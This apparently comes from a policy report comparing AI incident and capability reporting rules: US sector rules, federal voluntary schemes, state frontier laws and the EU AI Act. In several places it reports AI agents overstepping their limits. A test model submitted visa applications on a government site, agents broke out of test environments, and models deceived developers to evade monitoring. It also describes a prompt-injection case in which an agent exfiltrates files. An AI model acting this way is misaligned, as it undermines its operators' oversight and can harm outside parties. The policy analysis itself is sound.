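| Defence contractors, under the contract clause DFARS 252.204-7012 | A cyber incident that affects sensitive defence information, the systems holding it, or critical support for military operations | 72 hours | The Defense Department |

The reporting deadlines start at different points. Grid operators must report within one hour, and banks within 36 hours, of determining that an incident is reportable. Defence contractors must report within 72 hours of discovering an incident.

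The first two rules apply at a slightly earlier stage than CIRCIA does. A grid operator must report a failed attempt to get into its control systems, and a bank must report an incident that is likely to disrupt it but hasn't yet. Both rules still require an attempted intrusion or a failure of some kind. CIP-008 would not require a grid operator to report that it had read about a model able to attack its equipment.

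AI developers can come under these rules through their customers. A developer that stores sensitive information for the military under a contract with the defence clause must report incidents itself. A company that provides certain services to banks must tell its bank customers promptly if an incident disrupts those services for four hours or more. This could apply to a developer whose model a bank relies on to process payments. The bank would then decide whether its regulator needs to know.

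Companies have a financial reason to comply with the defence clause. In November 2026, two companies and their affiliates agreed to pay the government a total of $18 million to settle allegations that they had failed to meet security requirements in federal contracts, according to Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026). Whistleblowers brought both cases, one of which involved the defence clause. Both cases concerned poor security and paperwork rather than unreported incidents, but the defence clause also contains the reporting duty.

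Another older rule, part of a federal security programme for chemical plants, let each plant's own response plan determine which cyber incidents were "significant" enough to report, according to a table of federal rules by the R Street Institute (2022). AI developers similarly choose their own capability thresholds. This approach spares the government from writing a technical definition, but two plants could suffer the same attack and only one might have to report it.

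### Should AI be a critical infrastructure sector?

In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit group, proposed that the government designate AI as critical infrastructure and put CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reports that the group would define the sector to include model designs and weights, systems for evaluating and aligning models, data centres, chips and the platforms through which people use AI.

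Designation is mostly a way to organise government help. Each sector has a lead federal agency and usually a council of companies that works with it. Companies can get threat intelligence, security software and help recovering from attacks, often for free. Designation also affects which industries agencies prioritise when resources are short.

Designating infrastructure as critical does not create a duty to report incidents. The clearest example is election infrastructure, which the Department of Homeland Security designated as critical in January 2017. More than seven years later, CISA wrote in its CIRCIA proposal that companies supplying technology specifically for elections were still not subject to any federal requirement to report cyber incidents. CISA proposed a criterion to cover them, but the rule has not been finalized.

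Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector might not bring AI companies under CIRCIA. The Act covers entities in a critical infrastructure sector "as defined in Presidential Policy Directive 21", and that directive lists 16 sectors. If a president added AI as a seventeenth in a new document, a company could argue that the Act still refers to the old list. The question has not come up, because a White House memorandum issued after the directive kept the same sectors. Congress could settle it with a short amendment. The answer would hardly matter for the big developers, because they are probably already covered through the information technology sector.

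The strongest argument for designating AI as critical infrastructure is that it would help protect AI companies. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, who proposed the designation, argue that AI "already bears all the hallmarks of critical infrastructure". Many public services and businesses depend on a handful of models, so one successful attack could spread through several sectors at once. Most of the leading developers and much of their computing power are in the United States, which makes them attractive targets. Physical attack is also a danger, since Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the past year. Maksimov favours CISA as the lead agency because it already manages eight sectors and has experience with problems that cross industries.

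Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that he expects the government to treat at least frontier models as critical infrastructure one day. But this could happen within an existing sector, such as information technology, without creating a new one. Supporters of the space and cloud-computing industries have also asked for their own designations, and each designation brings less special attention as more industries receive one. Hayden also predicted that agencies would fight over who leads. The Commerce and Treasury Departments have been prominent in the Trump administration's AI policy and may not want to defer to CISA.

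A more basic limitation is that designation addresses attacks on AI systems. It supports helping a developer guard its weights, but it does little about the developer's own model attacking someone else. A council of developers and officials who meet regularly might usefully exchange information about dangerous capabilities, but companies could still leave out whatever they preferred not to discuss.

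CISA may also have too few staff for the job. It lost about a third of its workforce after Trump returned to office, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026). In late November, the White House said the agency had added more than 200 people and expected over 400 more in the coming months. Staff would have to handle a new AI sector alongside CIRCIA, for which CISA had requested 122 extra employees in 2024, before the staff losses.

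## How does the US government learn about AI capabilities without a duty to report?

Federal officials know quite a lot about frontier models, although no federal rule in force in December 2026 requires developers to describe what their models can do. Developers let officials test some models before release and tell them about some incidents. In 2026 the Trump administration tried to make this cooperation more regular. It issued an executive order on early access to models, released guidance on incidents, got six companies to sign a pledge, and set up a task force that is working on a reporting system.

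### Early access under the June executive order

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. According to the order's text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer that takes part would go through roughly these steps:

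1. It asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning that the model's cyber abilities pass a classified threshold.
2. If the model does count, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government must protect the developer's secrets and intellectual property.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help critical infrastructure operators strengthen their defences.

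Under the order's wording, the NSA's director makes the final decision on where the threshold lies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review (2026) take this to include deciding whether a particular model passes the threshold. They also note that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which usually handles federal AI standards, has only a consultative role.

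Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to selected partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April. The government could have it from 30 January, 30 days before the partners. An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days, which would have moved that date to 1 December 2026. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony for the draft in May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks lobbied against it.

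Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer only three days. The period counts back from the release to partners, so it doesn't apply to a model that a developer keeps for its own use. Officials might still hear about such a model if the developer asked them to assess it, but the order gives the developer no particular reason to ask.

One clause of the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The clause doesn't mention reporting, so it leaves room for a reporting duty under some other law. It also restricts only what officials can do under that section, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Commerce could therefore use export law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic's models ten days later without contradicting the order's text, though the requirement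 is hard to reconcile with its spirit.

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the tests and set the threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). It is unclear whether they met that deadline or which developers have joined the framework. The order does not require them to publish the framework or name its members, so outsiders depend on what officials and companies choose to disclose. Google and Microsoft had agreed in May to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. After the export order, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access. But a company can give access under its own agreement without joining the June framework.

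The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse in which AI companies and infrastructure operators cooperate to find software flaws and distribute fixes. This could give officials indirect evidence of what models can do. If a model found hundreds of serious flaws that human experts had missed for years, officials would have a fairly good idea of how useful it would be to an attacker.

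### The federal testing centre

A centre at NIST, part of the Commerce Department, does much of the government's testing of AI models. President Biden's administration created it as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It works with developers by agreement and cannot order a company to hand over a model.

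The centre has had few resources for its job. In 2024, Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the AI Safety Institute, far less than a leading developer spends on training one model. The centre's tasks have since grown, and in 2026 they included testing Anthropic's safeguards during the dispute over Fable 5.

NIST also plans a lot of work on AI incidents, much of which will involve the centre. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST intends to revise its main incident-response guide, set up a community of specialists, and study what AI companies should log and report. Its staff will have to do this while new models keep arriving. Thirty days is a short time to test a model that can use many tools and work for hours at a time, particularly if two developers submit models in the same month.

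The NSA has its own Super Intelligence Security Center, which can presumably use classified information that CAISSI's ordinary testers do not see. That may help the government assess hacking abilities. But the June threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon would not become a covered frontier model on that basis.

### The ten key practices of October 2026

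On 16 October 2026, CISA, the NSA and NIST jointly issued guidance called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents with little human supervision. Its ten voluntary practices begin with limiting what an agent can reach and end with telling victims, the government and the public when something goes wrong. According to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), it is the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing the environments in which developers test models.

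The guidance centres on the "SI control incident", in which an agent breaches its operator's limits without being told to. Such an incident need not involve hacking or harm anyone outside the company. An agent could cause one by making an unauthorized payment or moving machinery it was not supposed to touch. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of becoming one.

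The agencies exclude actions that an attacker caused. If an agent follows hidden instructions on a web page and emails out confidential files, the agencies treat the agent as instructed, even though its operator did not want the files sent. The company may still have suffered an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

The key practices call for an agent's developer to report a break-in by the agent, while CIRCIA generally leaves that to the victim. The developer is more likely to know what the agent was doing and why.

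They are much less useful for learning about capabilities. A successful test attack on a replica of a power company's network is not a control incident, because the model did what the testers asked. If the model also broke out of the test environment without being told to, that would be a control incident, and an honest report would show how good the model is at escaping. The government would not hear about an equally capable model that followed instructions, even though a criminal might well prefer one.

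According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the ninth practice, "Notify Government", is for a developer to first meet its legal obligations, including any duty to report to CISA. The developer should then voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA's centre about the AI-specific aspects of both incidents and near misses. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, since a list of compromised systems would leave out the most useful information.

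Neither that summary nor the one in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions a deadline for the voluntary reports. The tenth practice recommends sharing details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate, which companies can interpret loosely. In 2026, OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a security company executive.

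The practices could still gain some legal force. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, writing in the National Law Review, expect them to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably. If an AI agent wrecked a company's network, the company could point out in court that the developer had ignored official advice on containing agents. The lawyers also suggest that companies have a lawyer direct incident investigations where appropriate, so that the results stay legally privileged. This is sensible advice for a company, but the company will hesitate to show a privileged report to the government.

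### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is a one-page pledge by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The signatories promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The standards are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding".

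Officials and the companies agreed on some dates on 3 December, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

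These commitments should produce a lot of information about models, but mainly for the companies themselves. The government does not gain a right to see an auditor's findings just because a company hired the auditor.

The audits also differ from tests of what AI systems can do. According to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and the companies will try to prevent their tools from hacking "in unintended ways". A model that can shut down a power grid but does so only on request could pass such an audit. An auditor might still examine that ability, depending on the contract.

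### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

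The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That period ends on 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". It did not discuss new laws or rules.

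Michael's job is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Because it would include jailbreaks, the system would come closer to capability reporting than CIRCIA does. A jailbreak shows what a model can do when its safeguards fail, so to explain why a jailbreak matters, a developer may have to describe a dangerous ability. A dangerous ability that a developer finds without a jailbreak or a breach would fit only under "other problems", if anywhere.

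The task force has already talked as if reporting were compulsory. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that a test model had submitted visa applications through a State Department website, the task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They also called reporting a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios account. Despite the headline, the article mentions no penalty or means of enforcement. The task force can't create a legal duty by issuing a statement, because such a duty requires a statute or a regulation from an agency with the power to issue it.

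Clayton seems to recognise this. He said on 17 October that the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). It is also considering how officials could independently check companies' safety claims. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor insists that the government will not rely only on companies to vouch for themselves. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance. This arrangement would go further than the accord, if the task force recommends it.

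### What voluntary reporting does well

Voluntary reporting can start sooner than mandatory reporting. Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but companies still have no duty to report under it. Voluntary reports can also reach the government faster. Under BIS's 2024 proposal, a discovery could have taken four months to reach the government, whereas a developer can call the NSA the same day.

Early access also lets officials test the model themselves, which they can't do with a written report. Under the June order, the government can run its own tests on every model it receives and compare the results. This matters because two developers may test the same ability differently or give their models different amounts of time to succeed.

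The tests can also draw on secret information. The NSA may know which weaknesses foreign spies look for, and it would be foolish to publish them in a regulation. A secret threshold is easier to change when models improve, since nobody has to amend a public rule. But a developer cannot work out for itself whether its model is covered, and most outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible. If the NSA set the threshold so high that no model ever reached it, the public might not find out.

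The other main argument for a voluntary system is that companies are less candid when they could be fined. Clayton wants developers and the government to have a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue that does not hold companies back.

Reporting can still be risky for a company, even without a fine for failing to report. Ferguson's FTC can sue companies for misleading their customers, so a developer might hesitate to tell the task force that a safeguard it had advertised did not work. CIRCIA limits how regulators can use what companies report to CISA, but under the key practices, AI-specific details go to CAISSI and the NSA, where a company might not have the same protection. A promise of relief from liability would make candour less risky, but the milestones the White House announced on 3 December concern audits and internal controls.

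### What companies can leave out

A developer can also report nothing, or only what makes it look responsible. It might tell officials about a near miss that its monitors caught but not one they missed, although the second would be much more useful to other developers. Officials who received only the first kind of report would conclude that monitoring works better than it does.

Voluntary reporting may also make honest companies look worse than their rivals. If one developer reports ten near misses and its rival reports none, the first may have worse controls, or it may just have better monitoring and more conscientious managers. Officials cannot tell which without common rules on what to look for and when to report it, so the first developer may see little reason to keep reporting.

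Voluntary reporting is also likely to be uneven, and the government could miss the reports it most needs. Large developers with government contracts have lobbyists, security staff and good reasons to keep officials happy. A small laboratory may have none of these, and a developer with poor safety practices has more to hide.

More reports would help little if agencies lacked the staff to read them. CISA is still rebuilding after its staff losses, and CAISI has to test models as well as receive reports. These limits weaken the claim that voluntary reports will bring a quick response. A mandatory system would have the same problem, probably on a larger scale, so the staff shortage is more an argument for hiring than for either voluntary or mandatory reporting.

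### How voluntary is it?

Lennett reports two opposite complaints about the June framework. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order is voluntary and "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, thinks its "voluntarism" is a fiction and that such orders give officials more ways to control AI.

Thierer's complaint looked stronger after the government used export controls against Anthropic. Nobody can fine a developer for staying out of the framework, but after Kessler's warning to Congress, any developer with many foreign users has to consider the risk of a similar order before refusing an NSA request.

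Developers also face gentler pressures to join. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) suggested that taking part may become an industry norm. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. The firm also thought the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight, which gives developers a reason to join early and influence how it works.

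The export-control threat probably most affects the company actions that officials can see. Officials know whether a company has joined the framework and whether it has handed over a model, so a large developer has little real choice about either step. They can't easily see which near misses a company left out of its reports or which tests it decided not to run. Companies are still fairly free to decide what to do in those cases, and the threat may even encourage them to stay silent.

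The threat also varies between developers. It has little force against a company whose staff and customers are all American. It is also weaker against one that has already published its model's weights, because export rules generally do not cover published weights. Even a developer confident of defeating an order like Anthropic's in court would have to consider how many customers it would lose while waiting for the ruling.

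## Which laws already require frontier developers to report, and what do they ask for?

Frontier developers must already report to governments under general AI laws in American states and the European Union, but not under US federal law or the sector rules. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. These laws give governments some information about what models can do, but none of them requires a developer to report promptly just because it has discovered a dangerous capability.

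### Incidents under California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold the Biden administration used. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that has raised billions but sells very little is not large, however powerful its model.

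Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
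- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

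These definitions are narrow. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft to California. CIRCIA, a cybersecurity law written for critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power companies, would probably require a report within 72 hours once its final rule takes effect.

The deception category is broader because it doesn't require a victim. But the model must actually have deceived its developer, so an ability to deceive that appears only in tests is not an incident. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 also did not cover OpenAI's hack in the summer of 2026, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls this a mistake. OpenAI has since asked California to expand the law by requiring developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get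 past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

An incident report under SB 53 can be very short, giving the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A large developer that fails to report risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers, so the law sets no fine for smaller ones that fail to report.

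### What California learns about capabilities

Most of the information SB 53 requires about capabilities comes from risk assessments. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it checks whether a model has reached them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

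Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. A developer may use its best model to write software or do research for months before customers get it, and the public reports would contain nothing about the model during that time. California keeps the summaries confidential.

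Suppose a developer's staff already use a model, and tests on 10 January 2027 show that it can break into well-defended networks by itself. Under SB 53, this result is not a critical safety incident. If the developer sends its summaries at the end of each quarter, California might learn of the result on 31 March. If the developer releases the model on 1 March, it must publish a summary that day. If the developer had neither released the model nor used it internally, SB 53 wouldn't clearly require it to tell anyone.

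Developers therefore have to report on a schedule or when they release a model, but not when they discover a capability. The developer also chooses the thresholds, the tests and much of the detail. It can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and would probably redact a precise account of a hacking ability. But it must keep the full version for five years, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The final law omits the Assembly committee's amendments on disclosing crossed thresholds.

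### Letting a federal report count

SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own incident rules. It works like this:

1. The Office of Emergency Services designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its standards for reporting incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
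2. A developer declares that it intends to comply by meeting that standard.
3. The developer then satisfies California's incident rules as long as it meets the federal standard. If it fails to meet the standard, it violates SB 53.

Because federal guidance qualifies, California could in principle enforce voluntary federal advice against a developer that had opted in. The federal key practices of October 2026 lack a clear reporting deadline, so they look like a poor candidate, and CIRCIA does not target catastrophic risk from AI. Even if California found a suitable standard, large developers would still have to send their internal-use summaries.

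### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definitions of a frontier developer and a critical safety incident almost word for word. It also requires the same summaries at release and the same regular summaries on internal use, except that developers need New York's agreement for any schedule other than quarterly.

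New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter, at 72 hours from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If a developer reached that point at noon on Monday 11 January 2027, its report would be due to New York by noon on Thursday and to California by 26 January. A developer that operates in both states will probably write one report and send it to both by the earlier deadline.

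New York also requires large developers to register. From 1 January 2027, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which they must renew every two years or when the information changes materially. Whether a developer must file depends on both its compute and its revenue. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but nothing about what its models can do. Officials can use it to find out whom to ask, whereas SB 53 has no register of developers.

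Under New York's RAISE Act, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the reporting system. The office may consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency, so New York might be able to ask for more information about capabilities without passing another law. Penalties apply only to large developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

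Illinois enacted SB 315 in the summer of 2026. The law sets the same 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines as New York and also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement starting in 2027, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The agency also receives regular summaries of risks from internal use, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

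Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring audits. From 1 January 2028, an independent auditor must examine each large developer's model risks and safeguards every year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report and give the report itself to the state on request, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

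Under the California and New York laws, officials mostly have to rely on the developer's own account. Under the Illinois law, an auditor might notice that a developer never tested for an ability its framework lists as dangerous. But the audit is annual, so it could describe a capability many months after the developer found it, and state officials get the full report only if they ask for it.

### Notification and incidents under the EU AI Act

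The EU AI Act requires a provider (usually the developer) to notify the European Commission when its general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act classes such a model as one with systemic risk. The notification is due within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of the provider learning that it will.

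Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, is above this threshold but well below the American states' threshold. A provider that expects to exceed 10²⁵ may have to notify the Commission before it finishes training the model.

Providers of these models must then evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, reduce systemic risks, and protect the models from theft. BIS's 2024 proposal would not have required testing.

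Providers must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

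A single death is enough to require a report in the EU, which has no equivalent of California's 50-person test for catastrophic harm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adds deadlines for first reports. The code is voluntary, and providers can use it to show compliance. Its deadlines range from two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to property. Providers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of a model's weights.

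These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million in California. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

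### Why the EU notification is not quite a capability report

The EU notification comes closest to a capability report because it legally depends on what the model can do, and compute is only evidence of that. The duty applies even if nothing has gone wrong. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, such as one like DeepSeek-V3, which took about a third of 10²⁵ operations to train, if the model's capabilities or impact are comparable to those of the leading models.

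In practice, a provider above the compute threshold can notify the Commission by giving little more than its compute estimate. The notification shows that the model is presumably among the most capable in general, but not whether it can shut down a power grid. If the provider files before training ends, nobody has been able to test the finished model. If testers discover a new hacking ability six months later, the provider does not have to notify the Commission again, because the model already has systemic-risk status.

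Oddly, a provider that contests that status to avoid the extra duties has to produce evidence about its model's abilities, while one that accepts the duties can notify without any.

The Commission can get more detail in other ways. Providers must keep documentation that includes their evaluation results and hand it over on request. Those that have signed the code of practice also promise to send the AI Office a report on each such model by the time they release it, covering its capabilities, the evaluations and why the provider considers the risk acceptable. This "model report" contains far more about capabilities than the notification does, but it is due only when a model is released, and signing the code is voluntary. A model that a company never puts on the EU market and uses only internally probably falls outside the Act, so California's authorities may learn about risks from such a model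 when the Commission does not.

The table separates what each law collects by the reason for collecting it.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start date** | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| **Because something happened** | Critical safety incident: 15 days | Critical safety incident: 72 hours | Critical safety incident: 72 hours | Serious incident: without undue delay |
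| **Because of compute** | Nothing | Registration, if revenue is also high enough | Disclosure statement by large developers | Notification within two weeks |
| **Because of an assessed capability** | Summaries of risk assessments, at release and about every quarter | As in California | As in California, plus yearly audits | Notification if the model matches the best; evaluation results on request |

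### Federal efforts to override the state laws

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the state reporting laws. Congress came closest with a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 to 1 in July 2025. In Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, President Trump directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

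In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement arguing that federal law already overrides conflicting state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replies that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state law. EPIC seems right that an executive order alone can't. A court could find that a state law conflicts with a federal statute, but general consumer law doesn't mention AI incident reports, so the FTC's argument looks weak against these three laws.

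The White House has had more success with persuasion. In February 2026, it told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill that would have required large developers to report safety incidents within 15 days. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

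In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), thought the draft could override all three frontier laws. In July the pair introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

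At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act would also require developers to report incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) lists theft of model weights and loss of control as incidents without mentioning any injury, so the bill would probably require reports that the state laws do not.

On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. According to Lau and colleagues, it would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, which makes Trahan's version more likely to advance than the original.

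Her approach, called floor pre-emption, could still produce disputes. Suppose the federal law required a report of every theft of weights within 15 days, while New York required a report within 72 hours, but only if somebody was hurt. Each law would be more protective in one respect, so somebody would have to decide whether New York's still applied.

The main argument for overriding state laws is that companies operating nationwide need one set of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warns that states may define AI products differently and that the cost falls hardest on small businesses (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His concern is reasonable for AI laws in general but much less persuasive for frontier reporting, because the California and New York laws apply only to developers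 that can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, and most of their duties apply only to those with large revenues. The California, New York and Illinois laws are also so alike that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard.

The main argument against a federal override of state laws is that states acted because Congress had not, and that they can respond faster when the technology changes. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, told the same debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which these reporting laws mostly address. A good federal reporting law might therefore satisfy both sides. Overriding state laws without one would leave American developers with no binding duty at home to report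 AI incidents as such.

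## Do sector rules outside the United States reach further?

The European Union, the United Kingdom and China all have rules on cyber incidents and on sensitive technology. Some of these rules cover more technology companies than the American rules do, or allow much less time to report. But none of the rules in force in early December 2026 requires anyone to measure what an AI model can do and tell the government the result. A British bill close to becoming law may let ministers ask about AI agents, though apparently only after something has gone wrong.

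| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 Directive | Medium and large organisations in 18 sectors, including cloud providers and data centres | Significant cyber incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours | In force through national laws |
| EU: Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks and other financial firms | Major computer incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it | In force since January 2025 |
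| EU: dual-use regulation | Exporters | Export of a listed item, or of an unlisted one for certain known uses | Before export | In force since September 2021 |
| UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, data centres, cloud and IT service providers | Significant cyber incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Not yet law |
| UK: National Security and Investment Act | Buyers of companies | Buying a large enough stake in certain AI companies | Before completing the deal | In force since January 2022 |
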